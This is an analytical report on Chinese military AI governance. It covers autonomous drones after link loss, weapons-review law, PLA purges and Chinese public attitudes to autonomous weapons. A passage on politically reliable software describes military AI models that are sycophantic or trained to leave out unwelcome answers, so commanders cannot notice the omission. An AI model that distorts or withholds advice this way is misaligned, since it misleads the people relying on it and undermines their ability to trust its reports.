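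Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because officers are also among the keenest advocates of automation. Zeng and Zhu are both major generals. New systems bring budgets and promotions, and an ambitious brigade officer may gain more from a clever scheme for assigning strikes than from defending tradition. But self-interest helps explain why these authors write so much about "the commander" and so little about the operator watching a particular drone. A commander's standing depends on controlling the operation, not on whether each drone in a swarm needs approval before it attacks.

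It seems most likely that the PLA's position is sincere and that its officers have their own reasons to maintain it. It deserves to be taken seriously as a limit on AI that would replace a general or write his orders unsupervised, at least while the technology is immature. It is a much weaker limit on autonomous weapons, because a commander can approve an operation, accept responsibility for it and send out weapons that choose their own targets without contradicting the principle, provided that he can still intervene.

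### When the link is cut

That last condition fails when the commander loses contact. Lim, Takagi, and Wang and colleagues describe no PLA text that tells a unit what to do when its link to a weapon is cut. The weapon could fly home, circle until the link returns, destroy itself, attack only a target that an officer approved earlier, or go on choosing targets. Someone has to program one of these responses or leave a default in place before takeoff, so every armed drone the PLA uses must have a set response, even if no written rule covers it.

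PLA engineers know that data links fail. Wang and colleagues found that most of the PLA's public discussions don't explicitly address what happens when links are inadequate, but researchers writing in military journals are trying to increase bandwidth, shorten delays, detect interference and reduce the effect of disruptions. They treat a lost link mainly as a technical fault to repair, which is a separate question from who has authority over the weapon while the link is down.

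Some of the missions that PLA authors want would, by design, put weapons out of contact with their commanders. The 2023 articles included proposals for groups of unmanned weapons to control the deep sea and attack ships from below, and for autonomous weapons to strike key targets far inside enemy territory. Radio waves hardly travel through seawater, so a commander who sends a machine into the deep ocean may make his last decision about it hours or days before it attacks. He could say that he kept final authority because he approved the mission, but he could not intervene once the machine was out of contact, as other authors in the same newspaper want commanders to be able to do.

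Wang and colleagues note that more autonomous weapons might need less constant data, so to an engineer, autonomy is one of the obvious solutions to a jammed data link. The writers who defend the commander's authority have not said publicly whether he may use autonomy for this purpose.

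## Chinese law, weapons review and ethics rules

China is bound by the main treaties on the conduct of war, one of which requires it to check whether each new weapon would be lawful. A proper check of an armed drone would have to establish what the drone does when its communications link fails. But China publishes neither a detailed procedure for these checks nor their results, so outsiders cannot tell whether a check has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

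### From Geneva to a Chinese brigade

China ratified the Geneva Conventions in 1956 and Additional Protocols I and II in 1983. The Conventions protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. Protocol I covers wars between states and contains the detailed rules on choosing targets, while the much shorter Protocol II covers civil wars.

Article 70 of China's National Defense Law commits the country to following the treaties it has joined. According to Gerald Mako in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), this makes China's commitments under the law of war part of Chinese law. It does so only in general terms, because the article doesn't name any weapon, procedure or responsible official. China's constitution also requires the armed forces to obey the law.

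Article 446 of China's criminal code punishes soldiers who cruelly injure innocent residents in a war zone. A prosecutor could use it against an officer who deliberately sent drones to kill villagers, but would struggle to convict one who relied on a drone that misidentified a bus as a missile launcher.

In a war over Taiwan, Beijing might call the fighting an internal affair, to which Protocol I would not apply, because it regards the island as part of China. Article 70 might not apply either, because it belongs to a chapter on foreign military relations. Protocol II, which covers civil wars, forbids attacks on civilians but doesn't state the duties to avoid excessive harm and take precautions. The ICRC holds that customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed, imposes those duties in civil wars too. The duty to review weapons would still apply, because it arises when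 a state develops or acquires a weapon, before anyone knows where the weapon will be used.

### What a review would have to test

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". It doesn't specify who should decide or how, or require the state to publish its conclusion. Some weapons are unlawful by design, such as a laser built to blind people. An autonomous weapon is harder to judge, because the same software can be accurate in a desert and dangerous in a town.

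Before an army buys a drone that hunts mobile artillery, reviewers need a written statement to test it against. The statement must cover where the drone will fly, for how long, what it may attack and how many civilians are likely to be nearby.

The reviewers then have to check that the drone's software can tell a gun from a lorry or a crane. The drone may also encounter a gun crew trying to surrender. The law protects the crew, even though the gun beside them looks the same as before. If the software cannot recognise surrender, the reviewers could require a person to watch each attack, or forbid the drone's use where surrender is likely.

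The share of the drone's attacks that hit the wrong target depends on its surroundings as well as its error rate. Suppose the drone finds nine guns in ten and mistakes one lorry in fifty for a gun. In a valley with 10 guns and 50 lorries, it would pick out nine guns and one lorry. On a road network with 10 guns and 500 lorries, the same software would pick out nine guns and ten lorries, so more than half its attacks would hit lorries.

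Rare errors take a lot of testing to rule out. The reviewers would have to show the drone about 3,000 lorries without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that it misidentifies fewer than one in a thousand. They would also learn little from tests on clear summer days about how it performs in snow or smoke, or when an enemy puts a plywood gun barrel on a tractor.

An attack on a correctly identified gun may still be unlawful if the gun is next to a clinic. Either the software must detect the clinic and call off the attack, or the commander must limit the drone in advance to places where he has already judged the likely harm.

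The reviewers also have to learn who can stop the drone and how quickly. If a recall signal takes 20 seconds to work and the drone strikes 12 seconds after choosing a target, the operator can't stop that strike, only later ones. The reviewers should jam the link on a test range to see how the drone responds, instead of relying on the manual. They have to repeat much of this work whenever engineers change the recognition software.

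A review like this would usually approve the drone with conditions, for example that units may use it over open sea but not near towns. Those conditions protect people only if the officer who launches the drone is told about them.

Decision-support systems may not be reviewed at all. Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree over whether that includes software that only recommends targets, even though such software can determine who dies. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

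### What is known of Chinese reviews

Mako found that Chinese military standards and directives refer to the principles of the law of war, but that outsiders can see little of how China reviews weapons. He looked for signs that designers had built the law into armed drones and targeting software, such as logs that record the reasons for a decision or records of a legal review, and found very little in public. This lack of public evidence is weak evidence about what the designers did, because defence companies have few reasons to publish such records, and Chinese companies have even fewer.

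China criticized national weapons reviews in its 2016 paper but has given outsiders little information about its own. Publishing its review procedure would have been an obvious first step toward addressing that criticism.

Slightly more is now known about how the PLA tests weapons. As of April 2020, it had released no public policy on the subject, according to *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020). In February 2022, the CMC introduced regulations on equipment testing. State media reported that they cover performance tests, trials under combat conditions and checks on equipment already in service. A reviewer could measure a weapon's error rate at these stages, but the reports don't show whether a lawyer sees the results or can reject a weapon because of them.

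The PLA has lawyers, but in 2020 it had no direct equivalent of the US Judge Advocate General's Corps, the career branch of military lawyers who advise American commanders. Kania reported that some Chinese officers with legal training wanted lawyers placed in the chain of command. She found the law of military AI less prominent in China than in American debates, but some people there were working on it. In July 2019 the newspaper Guangming Daily printed an article by Liang Jie on the law of "intelligentized operations", and that September the PLA's Academy of Military Science held a conference on the legal issues of military AI.

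Kania also describes China's approach to international law as "legal warfare", in which it uses legal arguments to constrain its opponents while avoiding constraint itself. If she is right, some PLA lawyers work on legal arguments against American drones instead of reviewing Chinese ones. But PLA lawyers can do both, and she found no clear evidence that the PLA was more eager than other armies to remove people from decisions.

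Secrecy about reviews is also normal. In an earlier article for the Lieber Institute, Mako compared China's reticence with that of other major powers, which also disclose little about the autonomous weapons they are building. The United States publishes much of its review procedure but usually not its findings on a particular weapon, so the lack of published Chinese findings proves nothing. China does differ from the United States in not publishing a procedure.

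### The American directive and its missing counterpart

The US Department of Defense has published its procedure for autonomous weapons as Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The United States never ratified Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty rule. China has been bound by Article 36 since 1983 but has not published its own rules.

Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has defined "appropriate", and the phrase doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The testing rules are firmer, and require sufficient confidence that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts and will stay within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must stop the attack or get the operator's input before continuing.

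Senior approval is required before development and again before fielding, and three officials must agree each time. The Pentagon's top lawyer coordinates the legal review. A later version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings are substantially different.

The directive has large exemptions. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects don't need the senior review, and neither do semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon outright, and it doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons.

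The 2023 directive still seems to be in force, unless the Pentagon has replaced it without saying so. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an updated version within 90 days and a review every year after that, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September. Two weeks later, Oliverio still described the 2023 directive as the requirement, and no replacement was publicly known by early December.

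Ruben Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order to warn that a hasty rewrite could weaken testing and lead to attacks on civilians or American troops. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) instead emphasises that the systems forces receive must be "robust, steerable, controllable". A Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

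China has no known counterpart to the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Kania found none in 2020. Qi Haotian compared the two countries in a chapter of a Tsinghua University collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He cited the directive for the United States and described China's approach as "somewhat more explicitly regulatory", but the Chinese documents he named were a governance initiative and a position paper, both written for foreign governments.

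Qi was trying to show that China takes restraint as seriously as the United States does, so he had good reason to mention a Chinese military directive if he could. China therefore probably has no such public directive, though the PLA may have a secret one that Qi does not know about or cannot discuss.

### Civilian AI and ethics rules

China regulates civilian AI heavily, but its rules give little support to the view of some foreign commentators that it would restrain military AI too.

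| Rule | What it covers | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, article 78 of the 2017 text | Networks in China | The CMC makes separate rules for military networks |
| Data Security Law (2021), article 54 | Handling of data | The CMC makes its own measures for military data, based on the law |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023), article 2 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Outside the scope unless the public can use the service |
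| Trial measures on science-ethics review (2023) | Research at universities, institutes and companies | Unclear |
| Ethical norms for new-generation AI (2021) | Anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI | No stated exemption, but the norms are not binding |

The first two laws leave military matters to the CMC, so the military's own command writes its rules. The generative AI measures don't need a military exemption because they apply only to services offered to the public, and a model that helps a brigade staff plan an attack is not one.

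The science-ethics measures come closest to covering weapons research. They require outside experts to conduct a second review of research on highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. An armed drone fits the ordinary meaning of that description. But the measures are based on the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which leaves further rules on defence science to the State Council (China's cabinet) and the CMC. A university laboratory writing target-recognition software under an army contract might have to submit the project to its ethics committee, or the army might tell it that other rules apply, and no public case has settled which.

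The 2021 norms contain the most striking language, requiring that people be able to halt an AI system at any time and that AI always remain under human control. A year later, Chinese diplomats used almost the same words to describe acceptable autonomous weapons. No one can enforce the norms against companies, let alone the military.

Exempting the military from AI rules is normal. The European Union's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. China's civilian rules show that the state can impose detailed requirements on software, but they don't limit what the PLA may build.

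### Export licences for armed drones

Chinese law does regulate the export of armed drones. The Export Control Law and related regulations require exporters to get official approval for military items and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Mako describes both the State Council and the CMC as having a role in this approval. Buyers of armed drones have to supply certificates stating who will use them and for what. Since September 2023, exporters have also had to refuse to sell a civilian drone if they know it is for military use. In 2020 China joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids a transfer if the seller knows that the buyer will use the weapons for war crimes.

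These rules govern who receives a drone and for what declared purpose. As far as the published rules show, a drone that attacks without human approval could get an export licence as easily as a remotely piloted one if the buyer was acceptable. Mako reported that Chinese armed drones had reached more than a dozen conflict zones. He argued that if the makers leave legal compliance to the buyer's operators, it becomes harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. He also raised the possibility that the exporting state shares the blame for misuse it could have foreseen. The PLA needs no export licence for drones it keeps, so these rules don't restrain it in a war.

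Mako still thought the licensing system could let Chinese and Western lawyers discuss how to verify a drone's technical safeguards without first agreeing on broader principles. Qi thought China and the United States might one day share some of their testing practices. Either exchange would reveal more about China's weapons reviews than the diplomatic papers have.

### Whether law can bind the PLA at all

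Suppose a CMC regulation forbade drones to attack after losing their communications link, and a commander ignored it with the leadership's approval. A Chinese citizen could not challenge this in an ordinary court, because the Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state such as national defence. The military courts belong to the PLA. The constitution makes the chairman of the CMC answerable to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, but the Party also controls the legislature. A newspaper that discovered the breach would need official permission to report it.

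The argument is right that a legal rule cannot hold the PLA to anything the Party leadership has decided against, and a better-drafted statute would not change that.

The American comparison suggests that independent institutions can help defend rules on autonomous weapons but can't guarantee that they survive. Directive 3000.09 is executive branch policy, and a president ordered a new version with one memorandum. American courts rarely review how the armed forces choose weapons. But Gallego could read the existing rule, identify the safeguards he feared losing and demand written answers within two weeks. A Senate committee could also try to write the directive's central phrase into law. A Chinese legislator who wanted to do the same would have no published rule to work from.

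The argument is wrong if it treats the Party leadership and the army as the same thing. Engineers, procurement officers and brigade commanders far below Xi make most decisions about a drone, and a regulation can bind all of them without a judge. Armies everywhere rely mainly on orders and discipline to enforce the law of war during combat. Mako accepts that China's top-down system could in theory enforce uniform legal standards from the laboratory to the production line. A handful of state-owned conglomerates dominate Chinese arms production, so one order could set what most of the PLA's drones do by default when they lose their communications link.

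Mako doubts that this happens in practice, because the pressure to modernize quickly rewards speed over safeguards, which take time to build and check. His evidence is mostly that China hasn't published such safeguards, which would also be true if it had them and kept them secret. But the incentive he describes is real, and the Pentagon faces it too, as Trump's 90-day deadline suggests.

Central control would also make such a rule as easy to lift as to impose, because nobody outside the chain of command would have the authority to delay a new order.

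## Party control of the army and the purges of its commanders

An order to restrict or allow autonomous attacks by Chinese weapons would pass down a chain of command headed by Xi Jinping. He chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), which is formally both a Party body and a state body, normally with the same members. China's constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. Lim suggests that this "chairman responsibility system" now channels operational authority through Xi and his personal staff. Disciplinary rules that the CMC issued in late 2025 warn officers against implementing the system incompletely.

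Two officers of roughly equal rank lead each large unit. The commander runs training and fighting, while the political commissar handles loyalty, discipline and personnel. Both sit on the unit's Party committee, which makes important decisions collectively, although in an emergency the commander can act first and answer to the committee afterwards. Larry Wortzel of the American Foreign Policy Council told The Washington Times (2025) that this shared authority makes it hard for the PLA to match the American military in using AI in operations. It also allows a second person to object to an order. But the commissar's job is to make sure the unit obeys the Party, and he may know no more than the commander about whether a drone has mistaken a lorry for a gun.

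Many Western armies teach officers to tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. The PLA relies more on detailed orders. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the purges will make this worse by rewarding loyalty over the professional autonomy that commanders need on a modern battlefield.

### Two opposite predictions

Party leaders have good reason not to entrust the use of force to machines. They control officers with promotions, surveillance and the threat of prison, none of which works on a drone. A drone swarm that sinks the wrong ship could start a war that Xi did not choose. Drone swarms could also make a mutiny easier, because a plotter who captures a swarm's control station doesn't have to persuade any soldiers to follow him.

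Leaders who distrust their officers might come to prefer machines. Officers may plot, take bribes, hold their fire out of fear or put a patron's interests ahead of their orders, while a drone attacks whatever matches the target description headquarters loaded into it.

| Question | If the Party mainly fears machines it can't discipline | If the Party mainly distrusts its officers |
|---|---|---|
| Who could release an autonomous weapon? | A senior headquarters, one mission at a time | A senior headquarters or the CMC, by setting target rules in advance |
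| What could the launching unit decide? | Whether to allow each attack | When to launch, and little else |
| What could the weapon decide? | Almost nothing without a person's approval | Which objects match the rules set above |
| Whom would AI serve? | Staffs at every level, as advice they could reject | The top, by checking or bypassing the officers below |

Whether the Central Military Commission (CMC) fears the machines or distrusts its officers, a brigade commander could not switch on autonomy by himself, so evidence that Beijing controls its forces tightly doesn't show which motive is stronger. Suppose the CMC orders an attack on a line of radars. If it fears the machines, officers at the brigade watch the drones' video and approve each strike. If it distrusts the officers, headquarters sends a file of radar signals and a map, the brigade launches the drones, and nobody there can call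 off a strike on a radar next to a hospital. Xi would be in charge in both cases, but the brigade could correct the machine's mistakes only in the first.

Distrust can also extend to the people who build and approve military technology. In August 2026 a Chinese court jailed Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy head of the defence industry regulator, for ten years for taking more than 55 million yuan in bribes. He had also run the regulator's centre for reviewing military projects, and the court found that he had used his posts to help people with official approvals, according to Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026). The case has no reported link to AI, but it shows why Xi would still have to trust people if he replaced an officer with software.

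### The commission loses its generals

Xi appointed six other men to the CMC in 2022. The Party has since expelled five of them.

| Member | Main role | Year of expulsion from the Party |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | 2024 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | 2025 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | First vice chairman | 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | 2026 |
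| Zhang Shengmin | Discipline inspector, vice chairman since 2025 | Still a member |

The defence ministry announced the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli on 24 January 2026. China removed them from the state version of the commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Politburo approved their expulsion from the Party on 21 September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that investigators had found that the two men formed cliques, were disloyal to the Party and took huge bribes for arranging promotions. Military prosecutors now have their cases.

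At the end of October the Party's Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions, including those of Zhang Youxia and Liu, Caixin reported. Not all 33 were soldiers. The committee also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. He was already the CMC's only member besides Xi after the purge of Zhang Youxia and Liu, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). On 4 November Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, still counted two filled seats out of seven, and no new appointment was publicly known by early December. The CMC therefore consists of Xi, who is a civilian, and a general who, according to Lim, spent his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

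The purge reaches well below the commission. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) draws on a database of generals and lieutenant generals that the researchers built for CSIS. By February 2026 they had found 36 whom the Party had officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who had gone missing or might be under investigation. They infer many of the 65 cases from absence at meetings, which is an imperfect sign, since one theatre commander went missing and then reappeared before Xi replaced him. Of 52 key posts, permanent appointees held 11 and acting officers held 23. Another 12 appeared to be empty, and the researchers had no information on the rest.

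Xi has begun to refill senior posts. In July he promoted two officers to full general and made one of them head of the military's discipline body, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026). CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that new full generals had taken over key commands by August, but that many other senior posts still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders. James Char, a security scholar in Singapore, does not expect Xi to fill the CMC before the Party congress in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

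### Commanders who have never fought a war

PLA writers complained about their own commanders long before this purge. For about a decade they have used the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, decide what to do, deploy their troops or handle surprises. Another phrase, "peace disease", refers to the habits of an army that has gone decades without a war. These slogans come from campaigns to improve training, so they are probably exaggerated. But the PLA has little reason to invent such an embarrassing weakness, and its officers do lack war experience.

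Zhang Youxia was the most senior officer with combat experience. The Straits Times notes that he gained it in the short border war with Vietnam in 1979, the last time China did any real fighting. Few serving officers can have commanded troops in combat, so the PLA has to teach war through exercises and simulations.

Senior officers are also too few and too busy to take part in many simulations. Chinese researchers therefore built an "AI commander" to make the decisions in simulated campaigns, according to CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*. People still hold the real authority at headquarters, so the experiment shows only that at least one laboratory sees software as a substitute for scarce commanders in simulations.

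### Purges and AI as two answers to one problem

Lim argues that Xi does not fully trust his army's competence, and that he has responded by purging commanders he distrusts and adopting AI, which he hopes will make up for the expertise lost with them. Lim builds on a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who examined thousands of PLA procurement requests. They concluded that China's leaders may turn to decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

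The vacancies fit Lim's account. He wrote in August that the Central Committee could rebuild the CMC in a single session and that Xi seemed willing to tolerate the vacancies. The committee met in October, and the vacancies remained. But Xi may be waiting for the 2027 congress, when the Party would choose a new commission anyway.

Lim has less evidence for the link to AI. The procurement requests show what the PLA wants to buy, but not that distrust of officers is the reason. The timing also fits poorly if AI is meant to replace the purged generals, since Beijing set its 2027 goal of intelligentization in 2020, three years before the current wave of purges began. The timing fits better if AI is meant to help with the older weaknesses that the PLA's slogans describe. PLA theorists also want such systems for their speed, which would be reason enough to buy them even if Xi trusted every general.

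When Xi asked for more military AI in a July 2026 speech, he also called for a deeper fight against corruption and closer supervision of major projects, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. This is weak evidence that the topics are connected, because a speech on military modernization would normally cover all of them.

The purges may have little to do with AI. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow (2026) tested four explanations against the careers of 43 purged officers, none of which depends on AI: a cleanup of one corrupt sector, a fight between factions, Xi's need to secure his own power, and a drive to make the whole army ready for war. Wuthnow could date 15 removals to before a speech by Xi in June 2024 and 25 to after it. Of the first 15 officers, 13 came from the Rocket Force or the equipment department. Of the later 25, 21 came from elsewhere and 16 were operational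 commanders. Wuthnow concludes that the drive for readiness explains most of the removals, though he acknowledges that career records cannot reveal hidden networks and that Xi's concern for his own power may explain Zhang Youxia's fall.

If Wuthnow is right, the purges and AI are still connected, but by the 2027 deadline for modernizing the army rather than by distrust of officers. This matters for restraint because a leader who wants a more capable army has no special reason to take decisions away from officers once he has found good ones, while a leader who distrusts officers as such would keep looking for ways to bypass them.

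The purges could also slow down military AI. An official who has seen colleagues go to prison over contracts may put off signing one, especially for software whose quality he can't judge. No public data show that this has happened to AI projects. There is better evidence that the purges have disrupted exercises. Lin and colleagues found that in 2024 the PLA launched two large exercises around Taiwan, each within three or four days of the event that provoked it. In 2025 it took 19 days and then 12. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. Overall Chinese military activity in the region still rose in 2025, so the damage seems to be worst where many headquarters have to plan together. That problem might make the PLA want planning software more, even if the purges made it harder to buy.

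### Politically reliable software

Xi wants the military to obey the Party forever, and an AI system that fires weapons or advises the people who do would have to meet the same demand. No public PLA standard explains how engineers should test a system for political reliability. Political reliability could mean that only authorized people can direct the system, or that its answers never contradict the Party.

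Restricting who can direct a system would probably make it safer. Engineers would need to build in a way to authenticate orders, a log of who gave them and perhaps a lock that headquarters could activate remotely. These features guard against mutiny and theft and help investigators find out who ordered an unlawful attack. They would not protect civilians from an unlawful attack that the leadership had authorized.

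Political limits on what an AI system can say could make its military advice worse. China's civilian rules already require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules don't cover a tool that only the army can use, but a staff assistant built on a commercial Chinese model could keep the limits its makers trained into it. If a planner asked how the people of Taiwan would react to a landing, a model that avoids saying that most of them reject rule by Beijing might predict a short campaign with little resistance. It might also avoid saying that an operation Xi has praised is likely to fail.

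Political limits would do less harm to a program that recognizes tanks, because that task is not political. They would do the most harm to advice on whether to start a war, how the enemy's population and allies would respond, and when to stop. They would also worsen AI sycophancy, the subject of the *PLA Daily* warning that Liu described. If training makes a model less likely to give an answer that could also hurt a commander's career, the commander is unlikely to notice when the model leaves it out.

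### How bad news reaches the top

A leader can forbid a faulty weapon only if he learns about the fault. Suppose a technician finds that a drone's recognition software confuses fuel tankers with missile launchers in fog. Her report goes to a battalion, a brigade, a theatre command and then a department in Beijing. If each level passes on such reports honestly eight times in ten, about 41 per cent get through all four. If fear reduces that to six times in ten, only 13 per cent get through. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest change in each officer's behaviour could leave Xi almost uninformed.

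Officers have a reason to soften reports, because a brigade that admits its new drones don't work invites inspectors who may find other problems. But concealment is now dangerous too. The CMC's disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", and in 2025 inspectors had instructions to look for training that departed from real combat. A *PLA Daily* article that Wuthnow cites describes a brigade that used to wait for its alerts on Thursdays. Software trained on that brigade's records would learn that it responds quickly to alarms without learning that it expected them.

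An officer is therefore likely to report faults that an inspector would find anyway and hide those that only a war would expose. The most dangerous faults in autonomous weapons often appear only in war, because peacetime exercises rarely combine jamming, decoys and crowds of fleeing civilians.

Lim thinks false reporting mainly threatens decision-support systems that use records people write, such as readiness reports and supply figures. Systems that learn from sensors such as cameras, radar and sonar are less exposed, because their data doesn't come from people who might falsify it to protect their careers. But generals still learn how well these systems work from test reports, which people write. A recognition program trained on accurate images could therefore still be sent to the front with a false error rate.

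If a commander lied, the PLA's commissars, discipline inspectors, military prosecutors and courts could still pass on the news. But Wuthnow points out that Xi has purged leaders of the political work system and the military courts, and Wuthnow judges that the army's system for policing itself is broken. Xi is the only outside check on it. Wuthnow thought the discipline inspectors had escaped the purges, although Lin and colleagues list two of their leaders as purged or possibly purged. Inspectors who specialize in bribery may also be poor at finding software errors.

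Experienced generals can also bring Xi bad news. Some analysts suspect that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli clashed with Xi over how quickly the army could modernize, though nobody outside the leadership has confirmed this. If they did, Xi removed two people who might have told him that a new system was not ready. According to Lim's summary of his argument, Wuthnow worries that in the late 2020s better-qualified commanders will have less standing to challenge Xi's optimism about a war. The replacements could well be less corrupt but also less willing to disagree with him.

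### What outsiders can infer

No outsider has seen the rules on who in the PLA may release an autonomous weapon. Outsiders even struggle to learn who the PLA's commanders are. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that observers identified the new theatre chiefs in November 2026 from insignia and the seating at a meeting in Beijing.

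We can infer fairly confidently from these institutions that a junior commander would take a great personal risk if he let weapons choose their own targets without permission from above. That risk makes unauthorized use less likely in peacetime or at the start of a crisis, but it doesn't reduce the chance of authorized use. Xi can permit an autonomous attack without persuading a legislature or a court, and Wuthnow thinks the CMC no longer works as a source of military advice for him.

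The vacancies also make it harder to guess how well any secret rule works. The American directive requires three senior officials to agree before an autonomous weapon enters service. If a similar PLA rule requires approval from the chief of the joint staff, an acting officer may now be giving it, and he may hesitate to refuse a project that Xi wants. Or he may refuse everything, because delay is safer for him than a scandal.

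It is hardest to infer how much a weapon would be allowed to decide after its release. The Party's fear of machines and its distrust of officers probably both influence the PLA, but they could affect different parts of how it uses AI. Xi could use AI to watch and advise his generals while insisting that people approve every strike. He could also approve a list of targets himself and leave drones to find them. Both arrangements would be consistent with the Party's absolute leadership, so an outsider who knows only the PLA's institutions cannot tell which one the PLA has chosen.

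## Public opinion, companies and experts in China

Chinese citizens cannot vote out the Central Military Commission (CMC) or take it to court over a weapon. But the Party works hard to shape public opinion, which suggests that it cares what citizens think. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also relies on civilian engineers and companies for some of its AI. Public anger, or engineers refusing to write the software, could in principle limit what the PLA builds. Recent surveys give little sign that the public wants such a limit.

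### What Chinese respondents accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most detailed survey. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three of the uses involved lethal force, and the six varied in how much autonomy the AI had.

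| Average rating of each use | China | Taiwan | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.50 | 5.40 | 5.22 | 5.08 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.47 | 5.33 | 5.15 | 4.94 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.52 | 5.36 | 4.99 | 4.71 |
| Identify targets for future air strikes | 5.41 | 5.38 | 4.85 | 4.67 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 5.40 | 5.28 | 4.83 | 4.45 |
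| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.98 | 5.06 | 4.31 | 3.89 |

Across all six uses, Chinese respondents were the most favourable of the nine publics. Like everyone else, they gave their lowest rating to the system that kills without human intervention, but they still rated it well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Only people in Taiwan, the public most likely to face China's weapons in a war, rated that system higher, and the difference was negligible.

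Chinese respondents also tended to agree, at 5.49 out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This is hard to reconcile with their rating of 4.98 for a machine that does exactly that. The wording may explain part of the inconsistency, because the question described an AI-controlled "defence system", which a respondent could picture shooting down an invader's drones. Jungherr and colleagues think moral objections would have counted for more if they had asked about an offensive weapon. Many respondents have probably also never thought about the subject, and a person without a settled view can easily agree with both statements.

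General enthusiasm for AI seems to explain much of China's higher support for military AI. Across the nine countries, people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated its military uses 0.45 points higher on average, after allowing for their other views. Chinese respondents rated those benefits 0.69 points higher than Americans did. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.31, or three-fifths of the 0.51-point gap between the two countries in overall support for military AI. This rough calculation from correlations suggests that Chinese respondents support military AI more because they like the technology than because they particularly want to let machines kill. They were also the most willing of the nine publics to use military force, but this had a smaller effect on their support.

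An experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China had similar results. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, varied what people were told about the risk that an autonomous weapon would hit the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The researchers registered their design in advance, so they couldn't choose a hypothesis after seeing the data. Support for using the weapons was highest in China. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary by Peace Research Center Prague, the institute behind the study, respondents in all four countries reacted similarly to the information about risk, and the type of enemy made no significant difference.

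If Chinese people, like people elsewhere, judge autonomous weapons partly by how often they make mistakes, a drone that bombed a school could turn some of them against such weapons. In that case, much of their remaining unease should also fade as the software improves.

Older polling looked less favourable to the weapons. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), 60 per cent of 1,001 Chinese respondents opposed using such weapons in war and 32 per cent supported it. Among Americans, 52 per cent were opposed and 24 per cent in favour. Both shares were higher in China because only 8 per cent of Chinese respondents took neither side. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reported that 62 per cent of respondents across 28 countries were opposed when Ipsos repeated the poll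 in December 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

The 2019 poll question was about "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in war, while the 2026 survey question was about a defence system on a battlefield. That change in wording is large enough that it could by itself explain the difference in results, so they don't establish that Chinese opinion has swung from opposition to support.

### How far to trust the answers

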